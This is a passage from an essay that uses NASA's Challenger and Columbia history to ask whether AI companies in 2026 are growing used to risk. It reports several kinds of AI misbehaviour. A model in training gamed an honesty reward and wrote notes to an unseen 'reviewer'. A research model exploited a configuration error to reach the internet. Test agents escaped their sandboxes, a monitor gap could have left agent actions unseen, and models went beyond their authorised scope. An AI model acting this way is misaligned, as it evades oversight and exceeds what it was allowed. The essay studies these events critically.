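The testimony is evidence of haste, but it would show normalization only if the companies had once been more careful. Coxon himself had told *Wired* a month earlier that Anthropic was not yet cutting corners. The witnesses had all left their companies, and people who leave may see what their colleagues have stopped noticing, or may remember the company as worse than it was. Vaughan also started with accounts given after the disaster, and learned what NASA's staff had thought only by reading what they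 wrote before it.

### What stopped and what started again

In 2026 both companies stopped work that they could have continued:

| When it stopped | Company | What stopped | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of a model's training, which it undid | Training resumed from an earlier point |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, for about a month | It reinstated flagged tasks once fixed |
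| Summer | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Running again by 31 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training | It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

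Pausing after an attack that makes the news is weak evidence against normalization, because a company can respond to obvious danger and still grow used to faint signals. In *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that NASA always grounded the shuttle for problems that clearly threatened to bring it down, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

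Anthropic's actions in February and April are better evidence, because they came before any public incident. In February its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Neither behavior hurt anyone, but Anthropic discarded three days of training and fixed the tasks. During the April freeze, the company flagged over 10 percent of its training tasks for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

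Even this effort did not cover tests run by outside companies, where the July incidents occurred. NASA had a similar blind spot when it passed more of its safety work to contractors. The account of what Anthropic did in the spring comes from Anthropic itself, which published it while under criticism.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they used. It claimed that none of the routes would have let agents trivially reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

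Eleven days is short, but OpenAI used the time to look for ways its safeguards could fail, which NASA didn't do thoroughly with the O-rings. In an earlier pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, and that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

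OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. In September it said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Less than two months later it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, its cheaper everyday model, a "critical" cybersecurity risk. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public model rated "high" for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters at the same time.

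The delay may have given OpenAI time to fix the fault, or commercial pressure may have made a similar fault easier to accept in November than in September. OpenAI could settle this by publishing both models' results on the same test. *GPT-6 Astra*, published when OpenAI released the model in September, reported that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of test runs, compared with 48 percent for an earlier model without its usual safeguards.

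A score of zero gives only limited reassurance, as NASA's 24 safe flights did. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 percent of runs and OpenAI tests it 100 times (both figures are invented). The chance that it behaves perfectly in every test is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If it misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, that chance rises to about 37 percent, but a model used by millions of people would still misbehave very often.

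It is also too early to know whether the new safeguards will last. After Challenger, NASA grounded its shuttles, reviewed every critical part and promised to put safety ahead of schedule. But its new safety office never got the direct authority the commission had asked for, and budget cuts and political decisions undid some of the improvements. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up because foam had struck its wing. NASA had also learned to live with foam strikes, and the programme manager said "We were comfortable with it" a few days after the accident.

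### Whether a percentage can become a baseline

NASA categorized each of the shuttle's 60,000 parts by what would happen if it failed. More than 700 were in the same category as the boosters, whose failure would mean "catastrophe". In 1985 an engineer warned in a memo that the O-ring problem could end in catastrophe. The commission read the memo as a desperate alarm, but Vaughan found that NASA's staff took "catastrophe" as a routine label. After years of use the word no longer alarmed them, and when they were really worried they said they would have "a bad day".

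A "ten percent" chance of human extinction could also stop working as a warning. People in AI laboratories have repeated the figure for years, and some use it to mean that they don't know. If it has become a stock phrase, someone who is newly frightened can no longer get colleagues' attention by saying it. OpenAI's "critical" rating faces the same problem once it applies to an everyday assistant.

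A stated percentage can also become a literal baseline if companies judge each new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the existing risk. To use invented figures, suppose the background risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and a company's new model adds a tenth of a point. The addition looks negligible because it is only one two-hundredth of the background, but it would amount to 8.3 million expected deaths. If four companies each release ten such models, the background rises to 24 percent, although nobody approved more than a tenth of a point at a time. Each company would treat its rivals' earlier releases as part of the background, just as NASA's engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted.

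An unchanged estimate of the odds of extinction doesn't show that a company has grown used to the risk, since a leader who expected the progress of the past few years had little reason to change his estimate. Morgan Dwyer testified that no such percentage is acceptable. Her testimony is only weak evidence that companies haven't grown used to the risk, because NASA's managers would also have called a catastrophe unacceptable while they signed waivers.

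Better evidence would come from how people inside the companies use the figure. They are treating it as a baseline if they ask whether a new model raises the risk much above 10 percent but no longer ask what would lower it. Another sign would be an incident report that concludes the estimate hasn't changed without explaining what would have changed it. If the figure still affects decisions, one would expect release papers to state how much risk each model adds and the total added since a fixed date, and the companies to sometimes decide against a release because of that total.

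Outsiders can't yet check any of this. Vaughan could do her study because the commission had the power to demand NASA's records, and more than 122,000 pages of them ended up in the National Archives. METR's staff at Anthropic and the courts hearing lawsuits against the companies may see comparable documents about AI. The most useful would be those written before the summer of 2026, because at that point nobody knew which warnings would matter.
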